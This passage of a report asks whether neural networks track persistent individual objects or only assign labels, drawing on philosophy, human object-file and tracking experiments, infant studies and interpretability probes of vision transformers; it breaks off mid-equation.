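# Do neural networks track persistent objects or only assign labels?

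## The difference between labelling a thing and tracking it

A neural network that processes images, text or video can represent what kind of object is present. It can also represent which particular object is present, and keep representing it as the same one while it moves, changes or drops out of view. Suppose two identical mugs are on a table, one of them yours, and somebody slides them around. An image classifier will correctly label each one "mug" before and after the move, but those labels don't help you find yours. To find it, a system needs to attach a record to your mug at the start and keep that record attached as the mug moves.

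In this report, an *individual* is one particular thing, as opposed to the kind it belongs to. A *label* represents a thing's kind or features, and would fit any similar thing equally well. "Mug" is a label, and so is "white mug with a chipped handle and a coffee ring", because a second mug could have the same chip and ring. Philosophers make a related distinction between two senses of "the same". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* describes things that share properties as qualitatively identical, while a thing is numerically identical only to itself. Two mugs from one mould are almost perfectly identical qualitatively, but they are still two mugs. One of them is yours because of its history, which a photograph of the table after the move does not show.

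In the robotics paper *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, Santore and Shapiro (2004) separated recognition (deciding what category an object belongs to) from identification (deciding which individual it is). In one of their examples, a man takes a stamp from a drawer of identical stamps and posts a letter. When he takes another stamp the next day, he never wonders whether it is the one he used before. In another, a woman puts her glass down at a cocktail party, comes back to find several glasses on the counter, and may not know which is hers. Neither person can tell the objects apart by sight, but the man has an easier time because he knows he posted yesterday's stamp.

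To find out what people go by, the same researchers put 68 participants into something like a first-person video game, as they report in *A Cognitive Robotics Approach to Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects* (2004). The participants counted moving robots or stationary glasses, and followed a tour guide through rooms where look-alikes were wandering. Four conditions made the job easy:

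- seeing both objects at once, which proves that there are two;
- believing that only one object looks like that;
- knowing that the object cannot move, so that its place settles the matter;
- watching it without a break.

When an object briefly went out of sight and reappeared where it should have, people accepted it as the same object, and mostly did not notice that they had lost sight of it.

Outside the easy conditions, the robot algorithm that Santore and Shapiro built on these results has to infer whether two sightings are of the same object. If an object moving at its known speed could not have covered the shortest known route between the two places since the last sighting, the sightings must be of different objects. If it could have, the algorithm checks where the object was heading and which look-alikes could also have got there, and it may return "unknown". That is also the right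 answer for the mugs if somebody rearranged them while you were not watching, because looking at them cannot show which is which. If nobody else has been in the room, the mug on the left is still the same one, because mugs do not move by themselves.

The second condition on the list, a unique look, is the most suspect. One participant followed the wrong robot because he had never seen more than one at a time. "I had no clue that it's a different robot," he told the experimenters. As long as only one robot was in view, he could use the label "robot" as if it were a name. A network could often answer correctly in the same way, since in most photographs and stories only one thing fits a given description, so correct answers there are weak evidence of tracking.

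The difference between labelling and tracking shows when a scene contains several similar objects. *Vision-language models* take images and text together, and they can be asked to find, in a new picture, the particular object marked in an example picture. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a system called IPLoc that picked the wrong bowl when the scene contained several. The model attended to the category name at least as much as to the relevant part of the image. Removing the name did not solve the problem, as the attention of the model tested, Qwen2-VL-7B, then spread thinly over the picture instead of concentrating on the right bowl. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, did much better on a different test, a benchmark in *IIR-VLM* (2026) that asks for the correct individual, where it chose the right object 89.8% of the time. But a test that shows only pictures has a right answer only if the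 objects differ visibly, so a high score measures skill at spotting differences, which would not help with two identical mugs from the same mould.

Engineers sometimes build separate components for labelling and tracking. SAM 3, a Meta system, takes a phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object through a video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the system into a detector, which has to be "identity agnostic", and a tracker, whose main objective is to keep identities apart. On each frame, the tracker predicts where the objects it already follows have gone, the detector finds everything that fits the phrase, and a matching step pairs the two sets by how much their outlines overlap. The system treats any unmatched detection as a new object. Most of the networks in the following sections have no dedicated tracking component, and whether training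 has produced something equivalent is an open question for each of them.

### Several abilities under one word

People ordinarily use "tracking" for at least five abilities without distinguishing them. The table describes each ability using the mugs and lists what a test of it must do.

| Ability | With the mugs | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Individuating: representing two things as two, even when they look the same | There are two mugs here, and not one mug seen twice | Use things that no description tells apart |
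| Binding: representing which features or facts belong to which individual | The left one holds coffee and the right one tea | Swap features between things while the overall list of features stays the same |
| Updating: keeping the record right through change | You finish the coffee and pour in water | Change a fact partway through and ask for the current one |
| Object permanence: continuing to represent a thing while it is out of sight | A box covers your mug | Hide the thing, then check what the system expects behind the cover |
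| Reference: being about this thing, and not about whatever fits | The record concerns your mug even if a perfect copy stands beside it | Substitute a copy and see which of the two the system treats as the original |

In human vision, a temporary record that psychologists call an *object file* does much of this tracking. The next section bases its standard on that concept.

A system can have some of these abilities and lack others. Researchers can define binding, for example, in a way that leaves out identical objects. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features as a scene with a blue square and a red circle, and binding is whatever further information distinguishes the two. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a measure by assuming that no two objects share every feature, usually because their locations differ.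 That assumption is sensible for a single image, but it means that a perfect score would not show whether a model can track which of two identical mugs is which after they move.

Matching is also different from permanence. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) points out that a system can correctly match every visible object in one camera view to its counterpart in another without establishing whether another object is hidden behind them.

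A system can also consistently track the wrong object. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a robot controller that users ask for a personal object. When objects look nearly identical, its image matching sometimes scores a distractor above the real one, and the robot then acts on the distractor for the whole episode. Failures in which the system marked the wrong object from a single camera view made up 13.1% of all failures on one test set and 21.4% on another. A test that measured only whether the robot stayed with one object would give those episodes a perfect score.

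Reference is the hardest of the five to define. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates it. Sally has general reasons to think that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda has been watching that person, Bill, from her hotel window, and thinks he is happy. Both would agree that "the person at Disneyland is happy", but only Brenda's belief seems to be about Bill himself. If somebody else had gone to Disneyland that day, Sally's belief would have been the same.

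The same distinction applies to goals, so the question matters beyond computer vision. A system in a hospital might have the goal "keep this patient safe" or the goal "keep someone matching this record safe". Usually, both lead to the same actions. But if a different patient with the same details on file ends up in the bed, looking after the newcomer satisfies only the second goal. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the distinction in 1956 with the sentence "I want a sloop", which Crawford (2008) discusses in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. The speaker may want one particular sloop, or may just want to have some sloop or other. Philosophers often call these readings *de re* and *de dicto*, though Crawford warns that the terms do not match Quine's distinction neatly. A network that contains only labels would seem capable, at most, of goals about whatever fits a description.

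### Looking inside a network

Since a system with only labels can often give the right answer, much of the evidence has to come from a network's internal workings. Most of the models in later sections are *transformers*, the design behind today's language-model assistants. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are pieces of words for text and small square patches for an image. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The numbers inside the network at any stage are its *activations*.

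Each layer does two things, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. The first is *attention*, which moves information between tokens. From every token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes the corresponding values in those proportions. The second is a small network that works on each token separately. Both results are added to what was already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

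$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{per-token output}.$$

The transformer architecture has no dedicated place for each object. A mug may cover six image patches, and a character in a story may appear as "Anna", "she" and "the doctor". If a transformer links those patches or mentions to a single object or character, it learned to do so in training.

The most common tool for finding out what a network represents is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations. In its simplest form it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict, from the activations alone, whether a mug is on the left. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information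 about the mug's position.

A probe can recover information that the network does not use. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, or later layers may ignore the information. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property itself or fit noise. Barez and colleagues describe a safeguard against overpowered probes, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. This comparison does not show whether the network uses the information. The binding measure from earlier has the same limit. In scenes of 18 coloured shapes, Huang and colleagues found that the patch tokens of an image model called DINOv2-Large contained 92.2% of the information about which colour went with which shape, compared with 48.5% for the single token that summarises the image. They note that their probes do not show whether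 the model uses any of this information.

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by *intervening*, which means changing the activations partway through a run and checking whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer shifts towards the first.

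Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect a network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in one small image transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens between images left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered the count poorly. For example, the researchers took a square that appeared in both a two-object image and a one-object image, and copied its activation from the first run into the second. The network's answer changed from one to two. With three or four objects, the swaps moved the answer in the right direction but did not always reach the full count. These results come from a single model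 tested on artificial images.

Another kind of intervention erases information instead of copying it. Given the direction $w$ in which a probe finds a property, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and measures how much worse the network does at its task. As a control, one can remove the same number of directions chosen at random. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, concluded that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

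Interventions can also mislead. Erasing a property may change nothing because the network has a second copy elsewhere, and an edit that does change the output may have disturbed several things at once. In the most convincing experiments, researchers therefore predict the specific wrong answer that an edit should produce. For example, if a network marks your mug with an internal tag, moving only that tag to a second mug should make the network give the second mug's position when asked where yours is.

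## Object files in human vision and the tests that reveal them

Psychologists were separating tracking from labelling long before anyone asked the question about neural networks. They designed tasks in which a person who follows particular objects behaves differently from one who only registers what is there, and they arrived at the idea of the object file. *The persistence of object file representations* (Noles, Scholl and Mitroff, 2005) describes it as a representation, between low-level sensory processing and recognition, that follows a noticeable object over time and motion so that the viewer can identify it as the same object as before. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs, who gave the idea its classic statement in 1992, illustrated it with the onlookers in the Superman stories who shout that "it" is a bird, then a plane, then Superman. The onlookers change the label twice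 while referring to the same object.

### Features that come loose from their objects

An object file is only useful if it holds the right features. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that vision first registers simple features, such as colour, orientation and direction of movement, separately and across the whole visual field at once. In their account, attention is the "glue" that then combines these features, moving from place to place and joining those present in each place into a single object.

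If people do not attend to an object, they can mistakenly combine its features with those of another. Someone shown a blue circle and a red square, for example, may report a red circle. Psychologists call this error an *illusory conjunction*.

Experimenters produce illusory conjunctions by giving people too little time to attend to each object or by directing their attention elsewhere. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt did both in 1982. They briefly showed participants a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end, and asked them to report the digits first and then the coloured letters. Participants paired a colour with the wrong letter more often than they reported a colour or letter that had not been there, so misperceived features and guessing could not explain the wrong pairings.

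In Treisman's earlier swap test for binding, from 1977, people saw two coloured shapes and then two more, and judged whether the pairs were the same. When the second pair had the same shapes but with their colours swapped, many people wrongly answered "same". Those who answered correctly took longer by a constant amount, as if checking which colour went with which shape were a separate step from checking the colours and shapes themselves.

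In Treisman and Gelade's first experiment, six people searched for a target on cards of up to 30 letters, where every other letter was a green X or a brown T. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search time. A green T was much harder to find because it shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts. Search time then rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people took about 60 milliseconds to check each one.

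Treisman and Gelade also noted that people who are not paying attention are still unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, because they know what colours the sun and sky usually are. A network could use the same kind of knowledge to get ordinary photographs right without binding features to objects. Arbitrary combinations, such as coloured letters, are therefore a better test.

Brain damage can also disrupt binding. *Perceiving visually presented objects* (Treisman and Kanwisher, 1998) describes Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to both parietal lobes. Patients cannot see more than one object at a time, and they make dramatic errors about which features go together.

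### A letter that returns in its own frame

Correct binding at one moment is not yet tracking. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs needed evidence of a record that stays with an object when the object moves, and they found it with a task called *object reviewing*:

1. Two empty frames appear on a screen, and a letter appears briefly in each, for example an S in one and a P in the other.
2. The letters vanish and the frames move to new places.
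3. One letter appears in one of the frames, and the participant names it as quickly as possible.

The final letter may be the one that was in that frame before, the one that was in the other frame, or a new one. Comparing the naming times gives two separate effects:

$$\text{general benefit} = T_{\text{new letter}} - T_{\text{other frame}}$$

$$\text{object-specific benefit} = T_{\text{other frame}} - T_{\text{same frame}}$$

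Having just seen an S makes any S easier to name, so labels alone can explain the general benefit. The object-specific benefit requires more than labels, because the participant has seen the S equally recently in both cases. The only difference is whether the S reappears in its original frame, so something must have linked the S to that frame and kept the link while the frame moved. This object-specific benefit is small, usually tens of milliseconds, but psychologists have reproduced it in many versions of the experiment and now treat it as a standard sign of an object file.

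Treisman and Kanwisher report that, in later experiments, a picture in a frame speeds up responses to the matching name in the same frame, so the object file stores an object's identity as well as its appearance. Synonyms and related words, however, speed up responses to each other equally whether they appear in the same object or in different ones, as one would expect if the speedup comes from knowledge about kinds of things.

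People sometimes label a thing without registering it as a separate individual. When a rapid sequence of items contains the same item twice, viewers often miss the second occurrence. Nancy Kanwisher explained this *repetition blindness* as the visual system's failure to register a second individual of a kind it has just recognised. The failure is more frequent when the repeated items seem to belong to one moving object.

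Reaction times are useful because people's reports can differ from their object files. In *The relationship between object files and conscious perception* (2005), observers watched two identical objects that could have bounced off each other or passed straight through. They said which they had seen, and the researchers separately measured which object carried the preview benefit. The two measures gave different results, so asking a system which object is which is an incomplete test of what it tracks.

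### Following identical crosses

The objects in the experiments of *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) could be told apart only by their histories, whereas the frames in an object-reviewing task can look different from each other. Participants saw ten identical white crosses, and between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds while participants kept their eyes on a square in the centre. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and participants had to press a key only if that cross was a target.

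Seven students did this well, detecting 97.9% of the flashes on targets when following one target and 85.6% when following five. Once the crosses were moving, the students could not have identified the targets from the current picture or from a memory of the opening one, so they must have tracked each target from the beginning. The researchers kept the crosses from coming too close together so that each one could always be identified by its continuous path.

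Viewers could also do the task by attending to one target at a time, storing its position, and on returning to it choosing whichever cross was nearest to that position. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to defeat this strategy, with four targets among eight objects that moved faster and always had a neighbour close by. Eleven students identified 87.1% of target flashes correctly. The researchers then applied the one-at-a-time strategy to the same animations. Even at the fastest reported speed of attention, it would have succeeded less than 8% of the time, or less than 20% if it included predicting where each target was heading. In a simulation that used a more typical speed and allowed lost targets to be recovered by luck, the strategy reached 39.8%.

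Participants might also have followed only some of the targets and guessed about the rest. There were three possible answers in this experiment (target, non-target or empty space), so a guess would be right a third of the time. If somebody follows $t$ of the four targets, the expected score on target flashes is

$$E(t) = 0.979^{t}\cdot\frac{t}{4} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4-t}{4},$$

where 0.979 is the success rate with a single target in the first experiment. Following one, two or three targets gives 49.4%, 64.6% or 78.6%, each of them significantly below what the students achieved.

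Accuracy fell and responses slowed as the number of targets grew. In the usual version of the task, people can follow about four objects, and substantially more if the objects move slowly. Some vision researchers doubt that people have a fixed number of trackers, and attribute the limit to interference between neighbouring objects.

### Pointers and files

Zenon Pylyshyn explained the result with *visual indexes*, also called FINSTs ("fingers of instantiation") because they are like fingers placed on each target. An index stays attached to an object as it moves. Like a pointer in a computer program, it gives access to information without containing any, so it does not encode what kind of thing the object is or whether it has changed. Pylyshyn and Storm suggested that people maintain several indexes at once but check the indexed objects one by one when something flashes, which would explain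 why responses are slower with more targets. They left open the possibility that people do everything in parallel using a shared, limited resource.

Like an index, an object file has a part that picks out the object, but it also stores the object's features. The two ideas are partly compatible. Haladjian, in *Object-specific priming benefit enhanced during explicit multiple object tracking*, treats indexes as pointers that can be linked to object files, and found that the preview benefit was larger when people were deliberately tracking the objects. The disagreement is over whether the visual system uses the stored features to decide which object is which. Pylyshyn thought that it does not, and that even location played little part.

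Quilty-Dunn and Green review the evidence in *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*. In Pylyshyn's favour, people can track an object without noticing that its colour or shape has changed. But Bahrami found in 2003 that people notice such changes more often in objects they are tracking than in others, so tracking does add some features to the object's record. In 2006, Keane and Pylyshyn made objects disappear briefly during tracking. People did better when the objects reappeared where they had vanished than when they reappeared where their motion should have taken them. The visual system appears to have stored and used their last positions.

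Many psychologists have given an object's path priority over its appearance in explaining how people see it as the same object over time. If a screen shows a square above a circle and then, a little to the side, a circle above a square, viewers see two objects jump sideways and change shape, because those are the shortest paths. They don't see the square and circle keep their shapes and swap places. The preview benefit also follows the path that people see.

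Appearance can override an object's path, though. According to *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010), an abrupt change in an object's features can disrupt the preview benefit even when the object has an established history. When positions are ambiguous, colour alone may be enough to identify the object. In one study in Quilty-Dunn and Green's review, people moved their eyes to one disc in a ring of coloured discs, and the experimenters sometimes rotated the ring during the movement so that the eyes landed halfway between two discs. People's first corrective eye movement went to the disc of the original colour on 98% of trials.

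Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the visual system relies on different features depending on how informative they are. Colour is a good guide to whether a notebook is the same one seen earlier, but a poor guide for a chameleon. I expect any good tracker to adjust in a similar way.

### How infants count objects behind a screen

Infants use paths to tell objects apart before they use appearance. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested this with a puppet stage, relying on babies' tendency to look longer at unexpected outcomes. In their first experiment, 10-month-olds saw two screens with a gap between them. A toy duck came out at the far left and went back, then an identical duck did the same at the far right. Nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenter removed the screens, the babies looked for an average of 9.3 seconds if there was one toy and 7.5 seconds if there were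 two. Without the performance beforehand, they had shown no reliable preference. They had worked out from the paths alone that there must be two objects.

The next experiment used one wide screen and two different toys, such as a duck and a ball, which came out one at a time from opposite sides. An adult concludes that there are at least two things behind the screen. Babies like looking at two different toys anyway, so the test of whether they conclude the same has to account for that preference. The baseline rows in the table show the preference, and babies succeed if they overcome it.

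| Age and what the infants saw first | Looking time, one toy | Looking time, two toys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, baseline | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months, toys appeared in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months, both toys visible together at the start | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 12 months, baseline | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
| 12 months, toys appeared in turn | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

The 10-month-olds who saw the toys only one at a time behaved as they did at baseline. Those who saw both at once could tell there were two, because one object cannot be in two places. In a later experiment with familiar objects such as a bottle and a ball, 12-month-olds could tell there were two without seeing them together.

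The younger babies had registered the difference in the toys' features without concluding that there were two toys. In a third experiment, Xu and Carey left each toy in view between its trips behind the screen. Babies grew bored when they saw duck after duck, but not when a duck and a ball alternated. A probe that can distinguish a network's activations for a duck from those for a ball likewise detects only a difference in features.

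*Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (2018) found the same pattern with a different task. Infants saw a toy duck on top of a car, or a cup on top of a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only if they had seen one move independently of the other. Twelve-month-olds could tell there were two objects from their kinds alone.

Xu and Carey propose that infants begin with a general concept of a physical object, which they follow by its path, and learn later which differences matter for cups, ducks or balls. The researchers could not tell whether the 12-month-olds distinguished the objects by kind or only by shape. The change comes at about the age when babies start to understand nouns, and parents reported that the older group knew more of the relevant words, but this does not establish that learning words causes the change. Baillargeon, Stavans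 and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, confirm that infants typically do not detect the missing object in this type of task until the end of their first year.

### What counts as an object

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which things get object files. According to UC Irvine's *Objects, Object Files, and Object Principles* (2016), the philosopher Tyler Burge and the psychologist Susan Carey hold that the system tracks things that are three-dimensional, hold together and have a definite boundary. On this view, a mug gets an object file, but a shadow or a patch of light does not.

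E. J. Green defends a more permissive view in *What Do Object Files Pick Out?* (2022), on which the system selects and tracks whatever vision groups together by its ordinary rules, such as closeness, similarity and shared motion. Green argues that the evidence for the stricter view fits the permissive view equally well, and that further evidence favours the permissive one. Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses were flat shapes on a monitor, which suits the permissive view, although a defender of the stricter view could reply that the visual system takes such shapes for solid things.

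The choice affects what a test of a network can show. If Green is right, a video model that follows a moving patch of texture as one thing may be doing what human object files do. On the stricter view, the model would also have to treat the patch as a solid body, for example by predicting that it will hold together.

Another open question is how an object file uses the feature that made an object stand out. In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) had people find an odd one out, such as a red tilted bar among green tilted bars, and then tested their memory of it. People remembered the distinctive feature less precisely than the other feature, even though they had used it to find the bar. The researchers hypothesize that the visual system uses the distinctive feature to pick out the object and gives the other feature priority for precise storage in memory.

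In related experiments, people preferred to describe such a display with "That red bar is tilted" over "That tilted bar is red". The researchers take the match between this preference and the memory result as a sign that vision has something like a sentence's division between subject and predicate. The memory result is stronger evidence for a division within vision, since the choice of sentence could reflect how English speakers help a listener find the right bar.

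### A checklist for tracking

The human experiments suggest four signs that a system has something like object files. Not all of them are equally necessary.

| Sign | What a system with only labels would do | Essential, or peculiar to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| It follows marked objects among identical ones | Guess once the objects have moved | Essential, provided that visible paths settle the answer |
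| It favours continuous motion over appearance | Choose whatever looks most like the original | Partly essential: history must be able to outweigh looks, but how readily it does so can vary |
| It keeps an object's record when the object's features change | Lose the record, or attach it to a better match | Essential, though a drastic change may be a good reason to start a new record |
| It can hold only a limited number of objects | Show no cost tied to how many individuals it must follow | Probably peculiar to humans |

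For the second sign, a fair test makes motion and appearance conflict. For instance, two objects could exchange colours while moving along clearly separate paths. A system that follows the colours has failed to track the objects, even if its answers are consistent. Hesitating after an abrupt colour change should not count against a system, though, because people hesitate too.

A network that followed a hundred objects would still be tracking them, so the lack of a limit on how many it can follow should not count as evidence against tracking. A limit is only weak evidence for tracking, because crowded scenes also make objects harder to label. Pylyshyn and Storm's first experiment shows how to separate a tracking limit from the effect of crowding. The screen always held ten crosses and only the number of targets changed, so the scene was no more crowded with five targets than with one.

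## Testing whether an image model separates and binds objects

Researchers can use still images to test whether a network distinguishes individual objects and binds features to them, but not whether it tracks objects, because nothing in a still image moves. Most of the networks tested this way are *vision transformers*, which are transformers whose tokens are image patches.

### Which patches belong together

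Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, examined the activations of several trained networks for signs that they group the patches of one object. They used photographs from a collection called ADE20K, in which the objects already have outlines, and divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. They then trained a probe that takes the activation vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on the same object:

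$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b).$$

The probe learns the matrix $W$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. It multiplies the features of one patch by those of the other. A simpler probe would score each patch separately and add the two scores, but such a sum can't represent whether two patches match. If patches on one mug get positive scores and patches on a second mug get negative ones, the sum labels two patches from the first mug "same" but wrongly labels two from the second "different". In DINOv2-Large, the multiplying probe did better than the adding one from the middle layers onwards. It also did better than a probe that first sorted each patch into a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. The activations therefore contain information about grouping that class labels leave out.

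The accuracy depended on how the network had learned.

| Network | Training task | Best accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different crops of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object in a photograph | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match pictures to captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects and a probe that always output "different" would score 72.6%. Compared with that baseline, the DINOv2-Large probe makes about two-thirds fewer errors, and the MAE probe about one-seventh fewer.

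Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by shuffling the part of each activation that the probe relies on among the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple layer to outline individual objects. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network also did worse at its original training task. The researchers caution that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks, that dividing an activation neatly into "features" and "binding" is a simplification, and that they tried only outlining tasks. Shuffling may also have scrambled other information in the same part of the activation.

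The same work includes a small experiment closer to the two-mugs example. Li and colleagues composed an image of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance. In middle layers, it separated the cars, including the identical pair. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. By the last layer, it confidently classified many pairs of patches, one from each identical car, as belonging to the same car.

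The researchers also prove that a transformer can separate identical patches only by their position in the image. The network starts from $x_i = t_i W_E + p_i$, where $t_i$ is the content of patch $i$, $W_E$ is a learned matrix and $p_i$ encodes the patch's position. Two patches with the same content and the same position code would have the same query, so they would give the same weight to every other patch and end up with the same output. Two identical mugs differ only in $p_i$ and in what surrounds them. In DINOv2-Large, a patch's position becomes harder to recover in the late layers, which may be why the identical cars merge there.

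Separating look-alikes by location is reasonable within one picture, since an object cannot be in two places at once. Xu and Carey's 10-month-olds relied on the same fact when they saw both toys together. But if a network represents the mugs only as "the one on the left" and "the one on the right", nothing in that representation would stay with your mug after somebody moved it.

### Two objects of the same kind

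Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well on average by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to measure how much distance matters. For patches on a single object, the probability that the probe links them falls with the distance $d$ between them and then levels off:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

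On the largest objects in ADE20K, an early layer of DINOv3-Large gave an average probability of 0.74 for pairs of patches less than three patches apart and 0.50 for pairs 22 to 32 patches apart. The curves for smaller objects were nearly the same over the distances they covered, so the probability depended on distance rather than object size. On COCO, a second collection of photographs, the length scale $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ was about 0.43. All three forms of probe showed the decline, but its size varied between them.

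Singal acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. A network that fails to bind the far end of a long sofa to the rest of it might still represent the sofa as an individual, only imperfectly.

Singal's other result bears more directly on whether a network represents more than labels. The probe should reject any pair of patches from two different objects, but it did so less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it hardly changed when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. A cruder test, which assigns two patches to the same object if their activations are similar enough, had a gap of only 4.8 to 6.0 points. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 for small objects, where the probe otherwise links patches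 most strongly.

A network could use labels to tell a sofa from a lamp without representing either as an individual, but labels alone would not let it tell two mugs apart. The gap in the probe's performance between these two kinds of pairs suggests that the signal Li and colleagues found is partly a label. The signal must also carry other information, because the probe still separates many objects of the same class.

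This study has a single author and proposes no mechanism, and it compared kinds of network using one layer and one probe per network. How the probe was trained may also explain some of the gap. Most pairs of objects in a photograph belong to different classes, so a probe trained on all pairs can do well by relying on class, even if the network contains better information about individual objects.

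*Objects as Addresses* (November 2026), a newer study, avoids that problem by not training a probe. It compares pairs of patches from the same object only with pairs that span two objects of the same class in the same image. It also matches the pairs for distance and direction. For pairs on one zebra that are three columns and one row apart, for example, it includes an equal number of pairs with the same spacing that span two zebras. Without this matching, ranking pairs by closeness alone would put a same-object pair ahead of a different-object pair 79% of the time on COCO. With matching, this ranking does no better than chance (50%).

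The researchers applied the test to eight image networks. Ordinary similarity between two patches' activations ranked the same-object pair higher only 55% to 63% of the time. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. In the best heads, comparisons based on queries, keys and attention weights reached 62% to 81%. The values, which carry the information that attention moves, were better at distinguishing categories. Information about individual objects therefore shows up more in where attention goes than in the values.

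For each patch $i$, the researchers averaged the places to which its attention goes:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that patch $i$ gives to image patch $j$, and $p_j$ is now simply the row and column of patch $j$. They call $\mu_i$ the *attention address* of the patch. Patches on the same object tend to have similar addresses even when they look different. In photographs of several people, the addresses distinguished two body parts of one person from the same two parts of different people 93.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for ordinary similarity.

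The researchers also pasted exact copies of a zebra into one background. In DINOv2, the copies had separate addresses. When they moved one copy, its address moved with it and the other's barely changed. The separation appeared in layer 10 of 12, whereas Li and colleagues saw the activations for identical cars merge near the top of a larger DINOv2 model. The two results are compatible if a few late heads still separate the copies after the overall activations have become hard to tell apart.

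An intervention tested whether part of the query controls the address. The average key at each position follows a smooth pattern across the image, so a query can favour one region whatever it contains. Its score for row $r$ and column $c$ is approximately

$$w_1 r + w_2 c + w_3\, rc + w_4 r^2 + w_5 c^2,$$

where the numbers $w_1$ to $w_5$ depend on the query. The squared terms let the score peak in the middle of the image, for example over one zebra. In 215 photographs, the researchers took a patch on one person and replaced these five numbers in its query with those of a patch on another person. The head's attention shifted towards the second person. An equally large change that left the five numbers alone had little effect. Later heads, however, still favoured the first person, so the edit had redirected one head without changing which person the rest of the network associated with the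 patch.

An address is also less than an object file. The network processed the picture with the moved zebra from scratch, and nothing linked that zebra to its earlier position. The address shows that DINOv2 can individuate two identical-looking objects in one image, but not that it can track either of them.

The same study found that one of MAE's attention heads ranked same-object pairs higher 81% of the time, as good as any network in the comparison. By contrast, Li and colleagues' probe found little grouping in MAE's activations, and Singal's probe performed near chance. The studies used different model sizes and photographs, but the contrast suggests that a network can have the information even when a probe fails to find it.

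### Which colour goes with which shape

A network could separate two objects perfectly and still mix up their features. In the earlier example, a picture shows either a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. Huang and colleagues describe each picture with two lists, one of features and one of objects, marking each item 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.

| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
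|---|---|---|
| Features: red, blue, square, circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Objects: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

If the two pictures are equally likely, someone who had only the feature list could do no better than chance at telling which one was shown. The list lacks one bit of information, the binding, namely which features belong to the same object.

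For larger scenes, let $O$ be the object list, $F$ the feature list and $Z$ the network's activations. The binding information in $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $O$:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

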